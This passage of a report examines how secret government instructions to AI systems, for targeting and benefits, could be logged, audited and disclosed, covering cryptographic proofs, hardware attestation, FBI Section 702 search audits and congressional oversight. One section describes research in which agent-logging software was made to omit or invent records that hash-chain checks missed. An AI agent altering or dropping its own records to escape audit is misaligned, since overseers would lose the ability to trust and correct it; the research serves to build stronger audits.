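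The system's computing demands were modest in tests. A 287-byte proof took from a few seconds to a couple of minutes to make and usually milliseconds to check. If an agency hid which of 1,000 orders it was relying on, checking took about a third of a second. Adding up figures from 1,000 judges took less than 20 seconds, though counting how many judges had exceeded a certain number of orders could take tens of minutes. The researchers simulated all the judges on one computer with random data, so these figures leave out most of the difficulty of running such a system in real courthouses.

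The proofs also have a weakness in their setup, which requires secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, including the Supreme Court, generate them jointly, so that one honest participant is enough to prevent forgery. For classified military proofs, at least one participant should come from outside the executive branch.

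The researchers also propose the design for the secret court that oversees intelligence surveillance and for classified spending. It would be harder to apply to military AI. In the surveillance case, an independent judge issues the order, and the company can report an agency that sends it a request without posting it to the ledger. If the agency and the company collude and post nothing, the ledger cannot reveal the request, and the researchers rely on a trial judge to ask for the paperwork. Usually no judge reviews a military strike beforehand and no trial follows, and the same organisation may order the strike and carry it out.

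MIT CSAIL, the researchers' laboratory, announced the system under the name AUDIT. There is no public sign that any court has adopted it.

### Signed receipts and sealed hardware

Later proposals apply the same tools to other secret requests and to AI. *Seldom* (2024) describes a ledger that records secret requests to identify users of an anonymity network. The public gets statistics immediately and details of the requests after a delay.

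Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving an AI agent's command should write the record. If an agent tells a payments database to stop someone's benefit, the database signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and posts it to a public log. The agent cannot forge the database's signature. On a laptop, each receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds to create and took up 467 bytes, so speed and storage are evidently not the obstacle. But services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. In government, one department may run both the agent and the database. The receipts would then be independent only if another body controlled the database's signing key.

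Hardware attestation can confirm that the model named in the log is the model that ran. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The chip takes a fingerprint of the program loaded there and signs it, so an outsider can check which program is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) notes that this takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof about an AI model.

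*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes using such hardware for public grants. In the humanities case, the hardware might have proved which model sorted the applications and which standing instructions the model had. The plaintiffs would still have needed the wording of the question put to the model to show that the question was bad.

The hardware is on sale, but most large AI services do not yet use it in a way customers can check. Microsoft offers a service whose published policy lists the approved model and instructions. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon rented out the secure hardware but did not offer it in their main services for running AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document such a service. It estimates that companies could comply if a regulator required attestation within two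 or three years.

Attestation protects least against whoever has physical control of the machine. In October 2025, US researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel server chips to which they had physical access. An agency that runs its own classified data centre has the same access. To trust the log, outsiders would need seals on the machines or inspections as well as the chip's signature.

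### An unaltered log can be incomplete

These tools can show that nobody has changed a log since a certain date, but not that officials entered every instruction or that each entry was true when someone wrote it. At Minab, a hash chain would have preserved the outdated classification without showing that it was outdated.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a log alone cannot show whether entries are missing. The argument compares two possible histories, and it can be applied to air strikes. In one history, officers approved and logged every strike. In the other, there was one more strike, which nobody approved or logged. The log is identical in both histories, so its signatures and fingerprints are valid in both, and examining it alone cannot establish which history is real. To confirm that officers approved every strike, an auditor needs another record that would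 have shown the missing one.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* on software that runs AI agents and records what they do. They made one such program omit the model's reply from the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The program's hash chain passed the check all 28 times. Careful human readers also missed most of the changes when the researchers altered 115 other records. The panel flagged only 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

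A second record worked much better. The researchers kept their own ledger of everything that passed between the program and the model, then checked each record against the other. In one test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also exposed an unplanned fault in SWE-agent, a widely used program that had dropped some of the model's commands from its record in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 such programs and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the program.

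Governments already keep some records that can be checked against a secret log. If a targeting log shows 1,950 approved missile launches and the navy's stores are short by 2,000 missiles, someone must explain the other 50. A treasury's list of stopped payments could provide the same check for benefits. These records are useful because different people keep them for different reasons, though the defence secretary controls both the targeting staff and the stores. They also don't cover every action, since a cyberattack, for example, doesn't use up missiles.

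In *HANSARD* (2026), separate recording programs sit at the points an agent must pass through to act, such as the call to a tool. They number every entry, so a missing entry leaves a visible gap. An action that bypasses those points gets no number, so numbering can't reveal it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests detecting such actions by having AI chips issue a receipt for every job and adding up the receipts. If the receipts had to account for all of a chip's working time, an unlogged job would show up as missing hours.

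### Making the log a condition of acting

The most ambitious remedy is to build systems that act only on a logged authorisation. Web browsers already do something similar by rejecting certificates that come without a promise that they will be logged. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) explains that Sigsum, a free logging system, applies the same principle to digital signatures, so the recipient's software accepts a signature only if someone has logged it publicly.

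For government instructions, the machine that directly carries out the action would make the check. A payment system would not stop a benefit, and a launcher would not fire, until it received proof that an authorisation was in the log. The authorisation would have to name the exact case. Zhao gives the example of an email system that requires a person to approve both the recipient and the attachment in advance, because a general click on "confirm" does not show what the person approved. An authorisation for a strike would similarly have to specify the coordinates, the weapon and a time limit.

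An official who wanted to act without a record would then have to use a different system or have someone tamper with the machine. Either would require more people, any of whom might reveal it. The official could still enter a false reason, because the machine would check only that an entry existed.

The main drawback is reliability. A log that works 99.9% of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year, which is a minor nuisance for a benefits agency but could be fatal for a ship under missile attack. An enemy could also disarm a force that depended on the log by jamming its connection. The launcher might instead accept a signed promise from an onboard device that would send its entries to the main log later, much as web certificate logs sign a promise first and add the certificate afterwards. The weapon would then work during an outage, but the crew could destroy the device before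 it sent its entries. A numbered emergency override has the same weakness, and officers under pressure might come to use it routinely.

Governments would also have to rebuild many older weapons and databases, each with its own supplier and safety tests. One forgotten administrator account could let someone bypass the check.

Benefits agencies are the best place to start. Their payments usually follow a fixed schedule, so losing the log for an afternoon delays very little, and the safe response to a failure is to keep paying. Planned strikes on fixed sites could come next, since staff prepare them hours or days ahead. The rule makes least sense for defences that must fire within seconds, where the log should record the action but not be able to block it.

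## Who can audit the instructions and stop a practice?

In the United States, most of the bodies that may read secret instructions cannot stop them. Inspectors general and congressional auditors can only recommend changes. A special court can halt some surveillance but has no authority over air strikes or cancelled benefits. Congress can end almost any practice, but usually only by passing a new law, which the president can veto.

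### Access and power

| Overseer | Access | Independence | Speed | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Briefings, classified files and subpoenas, often disputed | Separate from the executive, but the majority party sets the agenda | Days for a briefing, sometimes years for contested papers | Can propose funding limits or new laws, which both chambers must pass |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Work inside the agency; the president can remove the heads of the main offices | Months or years | None |
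| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records, but little on intelligence | Works for Congress; its head serves 15 years | Usually months | None |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | What the Justice Department files or the judges demand | Federal judges with life tenure | Yearly for whole programmes, faster for single targets | Can refuse to approve surveillance |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified counterterrorism files | Weak since the president removed three members in 2025 | Often years | None |
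| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Warrant applications and agency records | Senior judge; Parliament must normally agree to a removal | Before a warrant takes effect, or within three working days if urgent | Can refuse a warrant |

A congressional committee cannot order an agency to stop a practice on its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision. If an official defies a subpoena, a criminal prosecution for contempt depends on the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch.

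Inspectors general are closest to the records, but the defence secretary can block an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security. The inspector general must report the block to Congress within 30 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) can sue for records, except those about activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence. In 2002 a judge dismissed the GAO's suit for papers from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force.

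When a British minister approves a warrant to intercept messages or hack a device, one of the commissioner's judges must normally approve it too before it takes effect. No American overseer has such a power over military AI. The British check still depends on what the agency discloses. In 2019 MI5, the domestic security service, told the commissioner about serious failures in its handling of intercepted data, years after its staff had first noticed them.

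Britain also does not require a judge to approve air strikes. In 2015, a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee investigated afterward. It saw the intelligence on the threat Khan posed but not the key papers that officials had given ministers.

### How auditors caught the FBI's improper searches

The fullest public account of an audit of secret instructions covers FBI database searches. Like a request to an AI system, each search starts with something an employee types, and the person affected almost never learns about the search.

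Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has let US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American communications companies without a warrant for each target. This includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. The FBI receives the messages collected for only 3% to 4% of targets, but its staff can search those messages for an American's name or phone number.

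The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) explains the legal test for the FBI's searches. Each search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts suggesting that it will find some, and be no broader than necessary. Justice Department lawyers checked samples of the searches against this test and had to report every violation they found to the surveillance court.

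For several years the samples showed no significant problem. From about 2016, the lawyers found more and more improper searches. Many came from "batch jobs", in which an employee runs a long list of names under a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

Poor records made the checks harder. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) required staff to write down why they were searching for an American, but the FBI did not. In 2018, the surveillance court held that the FBI's practices violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. From 2019, FBI staff had to give a reason before seeing the results, but could pick one from a menu.

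The violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the lawyers reported improper searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 they found over 60,000 mislabeled searches. In more than 90% of these, staff had searched for an American without marking the search that way, so the extra protections might not have applied.

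### Which reforms worked

| Year | FBI searches for Americans, official count | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million | Staff must choose to include Section 702 data; a lawyer approves batches of 100 or more; reasons in the employee's own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for searches about politicians and journalists |
| 2023 | 57,094 | A lawyer approves every batch; reasons come before the search; penalties rise for repeated negligence |
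| 2024 | 5,518 | A supervisor or lawyer approves nearly every search for an American; the Justice Department audits all of them |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The full audit continues |

More than half of the 2021 total came from searches connected with foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure, so using 2021 as the baseline exaggerates the later fall.

A change to the software's default setting probably did more than any punishment to reduce searches for Americans. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems searched Section 702 data automatically unless an employee opted out, and many employees searched it without realising. The FBI then required employees to opt in. The court saw a "precipitous decline" in searches for Americans over the next three months and found no other apparent explanation. Anyone auditing an AI system should therefore examine its default settings as well as what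 officials type into it.

The FBI rarely disciplined staff. From June 2023 to November 2024, it reviewed more than 800 matters, found negligence in six, and referred one employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct. Some staff still feared what they called "FISA jail", and several officials worried that colleagues were avoiding searches that could reveal a threat. Part of the drop in searches was therefore arguably due to staff avoiding searches they should have made.

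Compliance improved. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) reports a compliance rate of 98.5% for April to November 2024, and a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), gives 98.9%. At 98.9%, about 80 of the searches counted in 2025 would have broken the rules. Searches on sensitive subjects, such as politicians, religious groups and the media, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. This increase needs an explanation even if every search was lawful.

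The evidence for these results is limited. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General covered only one year after the 2024 law and relied on the department's own lawyers to decide which searches were lawful. The FBI's deputy director, Dan Bongino, declined a voluntary interview, and the inspector general chose not to try to compel one. The FBI's internal audit office consistently had more than a dozen vacancies.

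### Searches that nobody counted

The Justice Department audited every search that the FBI identified as a search for an American. But the inspector general found that a filtering tool in the FBI's main database had produced searches that the bureau did not track. An employee could run a broad search on a foreign target, then narrow the results to messages involving a particular American. This has much the same effect as searching for the American directly, but without the approval and written reason that a direct search requires.

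According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits on the programme, the Justice Department shut down one such tool in 2024, but the FBI then used a similar one, and the NSA and CIA reportedly had their own. If so, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* points out that audits also miss unlogged searches, which makes a high compliance rate much less reassuring.

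The surveillance court objected to these tools on 17 March 2026 but renewed the programme for another year. The ruling is still classified, so the public knows this from The American Prospect and other outlets, which drew on a New York Times report. A WIRED article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans* says the government's own 180-day deadline for reviewing the ruling for release passed on 13 September. Without the ruling, outsiders cannot tell how many searches went unrecorded.

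The court could withhold approval but mainly used that power to extract reforms. Stopping the whole programme would have been drastic. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that 63% of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information from the NSA. An overseer who could only switch Maven on or off would face a similar problem in wartime. A power to suspend one function, such as nominating buildings as targets from old records, would be easier to use.

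Congress let the law lapse on 12 June, but the surveillance has continued. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235–191 in April for a renewal until 2029, but the Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking it up. The court's March approval lets agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. In November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in collection.

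The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American, but only until 20 April 2026 at the latest. The FBI director, Kash Patel, has told Congress that the bureau now has "a continuous double audit". The House bill would add a monthly review of each search by Clayton's office. A second agency would then be checking the searches, but its reviewers would not find any missing from the log unless they could also inspect the tools.

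### Why a sample can miss a fatal order

Random sampling is good at finding repeated violations. Suppose 1% of an agency's 10,000 orders break the rules. An auditor who checks 300 orders at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, because the chance that all 300 follow the rules is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Now suppose that only one of the 10,000 orders is wrong, and it sends a missile into a school. The same 300 checks have a 3% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check 9,500 orders.

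| Wrong orders among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 95% |
| 10 | About 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

An agency can correct a bad habit after finding a few examples, which will improve its later decisions. But a wrongful killing may happen only once, and an auditor who finds it afterwards cannot reverse it.

Auditors are much more likely to find a wrong order if they choose cases by their warning signs. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 orders relied on old records or were approved very quickly, and there is a 60% chance that the wrong order is among them. If the auditor checks all 200 and uses the other 100 checks on a random sample of the rest, the chance of finding the wrong order rises from 3% to about 60%. The random sample is still necessary because officials would otherwise learn which signs to avoid.

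It is practical to audit every lethal strike. At one hour per target, about eight auditors working for a year could review all 13,000 targets that Maven helped US forces strike in Iran. Difficult cases would take much longer. But the Justice Department already reviews thousands of FBI searches a year, and a mistaken search does far less harm than a mistaken strike. Auditors could start with the first day's targets while the campaign was still under way, in time to prevent some mistakes from being repeated.

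### What the executive must tell Congress

Several laws require the executive to notify Congress of secret or risky military activity. Members can then object, but they seldom have a veto.

| Subject | When Congress hears | What the notice can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Normally before it starts; in rare cases later | The software and the individual targets |
| Sensitive military cyber operations | Within 48 hours afterwards | Operations that fall outside the legal definition |
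| Lethal or capture operations outside a declared theatre of active conflict | Within 48 hours afterwards | Most strikes in a declared war zone |
| Waivers of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive | Within 30 days | Systems the directive doesn't cover, and extensions of a waiver |
| Proposed notice for high-consequence military AI | 15 days before first use, or within 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances | Each later use of the same category |

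For an especially sensitive covert action, the president can limit the first notice to eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no prior notice must inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. In January 1986 President Ronald Reagan authorised secret arms sales to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine revealed them. The Justice Department then argued that the president had "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice.

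The cyber rule mainly covers military operations that have effects outside areas where the armed forces are already fighting, or that carry a substantial risk of retaliation or unintended damage. Forty-eight hours is fast enough for Congress to question a continuing campaign, but too slow to stop an attack that can destroy the only copy of a record in seconds.

Section 1061 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 sets the rule on waivers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the Pentagon must identify the weapon, give its reasons and say how long it expects the waiver to last. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. This improves on an earlier law, which required only a yearly report on waivers. Basumallik and colleagues would also require a notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver. Even with that change, the rule would not require the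 Pentagon to tell Congress about Maven, because the directive appears not to cover it.

A U.S. Senate bill from Kirsten Gillibrand would cover AI targeting systems. At least 15 days before first using a category of high-consequence AI, the Pentagon would have to send the armed services committees a summary of the tests and name the people accountable. In "extraordinary circumstances", it could wait until 48 hours after first use. Under that exception, if a new targeting system had first been used on the first day of the war with Iran, Congress might not have heard about it until a day after US forces had struck their first 1,000 targets.

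The notice would also come only once for each category, not for each recommendation. A separate clause requires the defence secretary to tell Congress within seven days about model theft, tampering and newly discovered dangerous behaviour. The secretary could choose to report a wrongful strike caused by an outdated record, but the clause does not require it. The clause would be much more useful if it also covered civilian deaths.

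### Overseers under strain

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. In September, federal judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again. The notice rule therefore does little to protect an inspector general who is investigating something the president wants to hide.

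The offices continued to work under other leaders. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general issued a review of the department's work on civilian harm. An inspector general can recommend that Central Command rebuild its civilian-harm team, which Hegseth had cut to one person, but cannot hire anyone for it or delay a strike until someone has checked the target.

The privacy board lost its quorum in early 2025, when Trump removed three members and left only Beth Williams. Its 2026 report on Section 702 is therefore a staff report that no quorum has voted on. The report is dated 2 April, about two weeks after the court's secret ruling, and its summary refers to the FBI's "previous use" of a filter function. The report gives useful figures, but a full board with members chosen by both parties would have been better able to challenge the agencies.

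Republicans have complained about secrecy too. The Daily Beast quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, saying in March that members were "just not getting enough answers" about the administration's plans in the Middle East. The Republican-led Senate committee then added a penalty to its draft defence bill, limiting Hegseth to 25% of the office's travel budget until Congress received unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including in Minab and in Yemen in April 2025, and unedited video of strikes on boats near Latin America.

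Congress had already used a milder version of this penalty in the previous year's NDAA, which withheld a quarter of the travel money until the Pentagon supplied video of the boat strikes. The new demand suggests that members did not get everything they wanted. Withholding travel money punishes the person responsible without taking anything from troops, but it is a weak deterrent to a secretary determined to keep a file secret. The Senate bill had not become law by early December.

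### The executive's constitutional objections

Presidents of both parties have resisted oversight on constitutional grounds. They argue that the commander in chief must control military operations and secrets, and that advisers will not speak frankly if Congress can read their advice. They also argue that a president who is responsible for the executive branch must be able to dismiss the people who work in it, including inspectors general.

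Trump extended the second argument to private companies in an order on 20 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026) reports that contractors must coordinate their answers to Congress with the White House and withhold communications the White House considers privileged. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) adds that a company that refuses could lose its contracts and the right to bid for new ones. The order's stated reason is that agencies will stop sharing sensitive information with contractors if it might reach Congress. The same week, the White House counsel told agencies to get approval before agreeing to testify.

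The order matters for AI because integrators and suppliers often hold parts of the log that the agency lacks. If Congress asked Palantir for Maven's settings on the day of the Minab strike, the White House could tell the company which communications to withhold. A contractor that answered anyway would risk its business with the whole government.

The claim of confidentiality is fairly strong for advice to the president and for the details of a future attack, but much weaker for a finished log of what an officer typed and what the software returned. Courts have never treated executive privilege as absolute. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes for a criminal trial. Congress does legally need a "valid legislative purpose" for an inquiry, a limit cited in Trump's order to federal contractors, as quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump directs federal contractors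 to coordinate with White House on congressional requests*. Examining how the Pentagon spends public money on targeting software should easily meet that requirement.

### What could change in January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January. Their committee chairs can then call hearings and issue subpoenas, which Democrats could not do alone in the minority. Legal 500 notes that they have promised intense scrutiny of Pentagon contracts from the first two years of Trump's term. Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* reports that Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight.

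*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what members of Congress should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Members would probably learn more from documents than from testimony. The most valuable documents would be the complete Minab investigation, the log of the software's recommendation and any warnings that commanders saw.

Enforcing a subpoena can take longer than the two years a Congress lasts. A House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021. Democrats will also lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so they cannot enact an AI law that Trump opposes.

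They will have more leverage over laws the administration needs. These include spending bills and Section 702, since the court's approval for 702 runs out in March. Himes would prefer to renew it before January but expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress has to do it. More than two dozen civil liberties groups want that version to require agencies to get a warrant from a judge before searching for Americans' messages. For the warrant rule to work, Congress would also have to apply it to the filtering tools and require agencies to log every use of them.

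## What must the public be told, and when?

Legislators and auditors who read a secret instruction usually cannot disclose its contents, so voters and victims depend on what the government publishes. It can publish information at four levels: the existence of an AI system, the rules for using it, totals of its use, and the facts of a single action. The US government discloses something at every level, but rarely enough for an outsider to connect an instruction with its result.

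| What the public could learn | Civilian agencies now | Armed forces and intelligence agencies now |
|---|---|---|
| That a system exists | A yearly AI inventory, with gaps | No inventory; announcements and the press have made some programmes known, such as Maven |
| The rules for its use | General policy, but seldom the settings or prompts | Some directives and memoranda, but not classified annexes or the current targeting doctrine |
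| Totals of its use | The number of AI uses, but not of decisions or errors | Civilian deaths the Pentagon accepts, but not how many targets software proposed |
| The facts of a single action | Usually only a letter and a case file for the person affected | Date, place and casualties of some strikes, but not the instruction or the approver |

### Inventories and registers

US civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the latest total at 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. About half are in use or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Part of the rise comes from better reporting. NASA listed 425 uses, more than 20 times as many as the year before, according to FedScoop.

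An inventory entry can help someone who has lost money. *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency* (Langevin, 2025) describes a Department of Veterans Affairs model designed to detect fraudulent changes to veterans' bank details. A veteran whose payment stops after such a change can learn from the inventory that software may have flagged it. But the inventory has no field for how many people a system affected, how often it was wrong or what officials told it to do.

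The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not submit an inventory, and other agencies leave national security systems out of theirs. An agency can also withhold an entry from the public on grounds that would justify refusing a freedom of information request. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) forbids agencies to withhold an entry to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. Even for a withheld use, an agency must publish how many safety practices it has waived. These are good rules, but each agency applies them to its own AI uses.

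The most important entries are often incomplete. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses and finds that more than 85% of those in operation lack some required information about risks. Some information may be missing because agencies had until April 2026 to put the required safeguards in place. Agencies also removed the high-impact label from 32 uses, including software that sorts threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of these cases, their stated reason was that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

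Brookings adds that the inventories do not cover DOGE's AI projects. Even without that gap, an agency could have reported a grant-sorting chatbot under a collective entry for summarising documents, unless the agency classed the use as high-impact.

Since February 2024, Britain has required central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with people directly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records online in January 2025. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaign group Open Rights Group, counts more than 1,500 public-sector AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. Many of these contracts would not need a record, and departments have published more records since, but 33 was clearly too few.

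The EU's AI Act provides for a public register of high-risk systems, though the rules for these systems do not start until December 2027. Public bodies will have to enter the systems they use, with a summary of the risks to people's rights. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control will go into a part of the register that only the European Commission and national regulators can read. Someone facing deportation will therefore be unable to look up the software involved, though someone refused a benefit usually will be able to.

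### Rules the public cannot read

Freedom of information requests can uncover systems and rules that no register lists. For example, according to *Government Use of AI*, EPIC learned through state and local requests that 20 agencies in Washington, D.C., use automated tools for decisions such as who gets benefits or public housing.

The same method has worked for lethal force, but only after years in court. In *Statement of Hina Shamsi*, Shamsi (2022) testified for the American Civil Liberties Union that the union and the New York Times had to sue to obtain the Obama and Trump administrations' rules for strikes outside war zones. The government released Obama's 2013 rules in 2016. It released Trump's 2017 rules in 2021, after President Biden had suspended them. Both sets of rules had passages blacked out.

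Congress has since required a yearly public account of changes to the rules on using force. The United States Code's *Report on and notice of changes* (2019) requires this account to include the legal and factual reasons for each change. This requirement applies to the unclassified part, so officials can still put the most important changes in a classified part.

In its June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House ordered a classified annex within 90 days and described its subject only as "sensitive national security issues". Outsiders cannot tell whether the annex protects technical details or permits uses that the public text appears to rule out. The memorandum also calls for standard methods of testing military and intelligence AI, but it requires agencies to publish them only "where appropriate".

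Another set of rules is unclassified but still secret. A separate order in June created a voluntary government review of the most advanced AI models before their release. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reported on 4 August that the White House would not publish the testing framework, although it had gone over the framework that day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

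According to The Next Web, the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not. An official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The public knows the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

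Secrecy is easiest to defend for the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. It is much harder to defend for the definitions and procedures. Semafor reports industry concern that companies outside the meetings may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, and the Cato Institute (2026) objects that an unpublished testing regime violates the rule of law. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told the government's main AI testing centre to pause its public reports on models. Yet Semafor reports that officials told companies they planned a public event later in August to promote the framework.

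### What the civilian casualty reports count

Each year the Pentagon must report the civilians its operations killed. It must produce an unclassified version and publish it unless the defence secretary certifies that publication would threaten national security. The Department of War (the Pentagon's new name) *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all by three air strikes in Yemen that April. The Pentagon counted two killed and two injured for 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

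These entries give the date, place and casualties of each strike, which is more than any other regular US publication offers. Since 2022 the law has also required the "specific justification" for each strike. The Pentagon gave the same justification for all three strikes, that it had authority to attack a declared hostile force. It did not say who approved the strikes or whether software had proposed the targets. For a strike near Saada, its table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, but the text below the table lists 47 dead and 68 injured.

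The total depends heavily on who counts as a civilian and how thoroughly strikes are investigated. Fifteen other incidents in Yemen were still under review, and the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counts at least 238 civilian deaths. The Pentagon argues that it has intelligence and planning data that outside groups lack. But it interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites for the three strikes it confirmed because, it said, the territory was contested. It also counted no civilian deaths from its attacks on boats near Latin America, in which US forces killed more than 120 people in 2025. The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) quotes an official who said the Pentagon had "absolutely no credibility" on the boat strikes. Readers cannot check the count for those strikes, because the Pentagon did not explain what evidence made each person on board a lawful target.

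Late corrections show a benefit of publishing each case. After civil society groups sent new information, the Pentagon re-examined a 2018 strike in Somalia and acknowledged a third civilian death, that of a teenage boy. The new report also added eight deaths from a January 2018 raid in Iraq, more than eight years after the raid.

### How long a disclosure rule lasts

The rules on reporting drone strikes are a good test of whether disclosure requirements last. In July 2016 President Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish each year the number of strikes outside "areas of active hostilities" and the resulting deaths. The order included strikes by the CIA, which the Pentagon's reports do not cover.

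The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) covered 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 and put non-combatant deaths at 64 to 116. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, estimated at least 380. The office's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (January 2017) reported 53 strikes, 431 to 441 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. Nobody outside government could verify the official figures, but publishing them gave critics a number to dispute.

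The Trump administration published no summary. It ignored the May 2018 deadline, as Bloomberg News' *Trump cancels report on civilian deaths in drone strikes* (2019) reported, and Trump revoked the requirement in March 2019. His administration called it "superfluous" because of the newer Pentagon reports. Just Security replied that those reports leave out the total number of strikes, combatant deaths and everything the CIA does.

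Congress restored the strike totals by law that December, but only until 2022. Crow's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (2023) proposed extending the report to 2027 and requiring its publication online. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide*, which tracks these laws, lists no such provision for 2023.

Obama's order was easy to ignore and then to cancel. A permanent law requires the Pentagon's yearly report, which has continued through two changes of president, although the latest report reached Congress in August, more than three months late. A disclosure law should therefore have no end date, since Congress can end a temporary reporting requirement just by failing to renew it.

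### The case for secrecy

In May 1927 British ministers read decoded Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off diplomatic relations. They released only a few texts, but these were enough to reveal that Britain had broken the Soviet codes. Moscow changed its codes, and Britain lost access to the main Soviet diplomatic messages for years.

A targeting system could lose its value in the same way. An enemy that learned which vehicle movements the software associates with a missile launcher could avoid them, or stage them outside a hospital to provoke an attack. Facts that are harmless individually can also reveal secrets when combined. For example, the exact date of the newest image behind each of 100 strikes might reveal when satellites pass overhead. Announcing a new system may prompt its targets to hide, and allies may stop sharing intelligence that they fear will become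 public.

Benefits agencies have a milder version of the problem, because fraudsters who know the threshold for a check can stay just below it. Officials who expect publication may also give their orders by phone and leave nothing in the log.

These arguments justify withholding particular facts for a time. They are much weaker reasons to hide a system's existence, its error rate or a mistake that has already killed people. Four remedies are meant to protect the first kind of information without hiding the second: delaying publication, publishing totals, having someone independent decide what to release, and making secrecy expire automatically.

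### One strike and one mass cancellation

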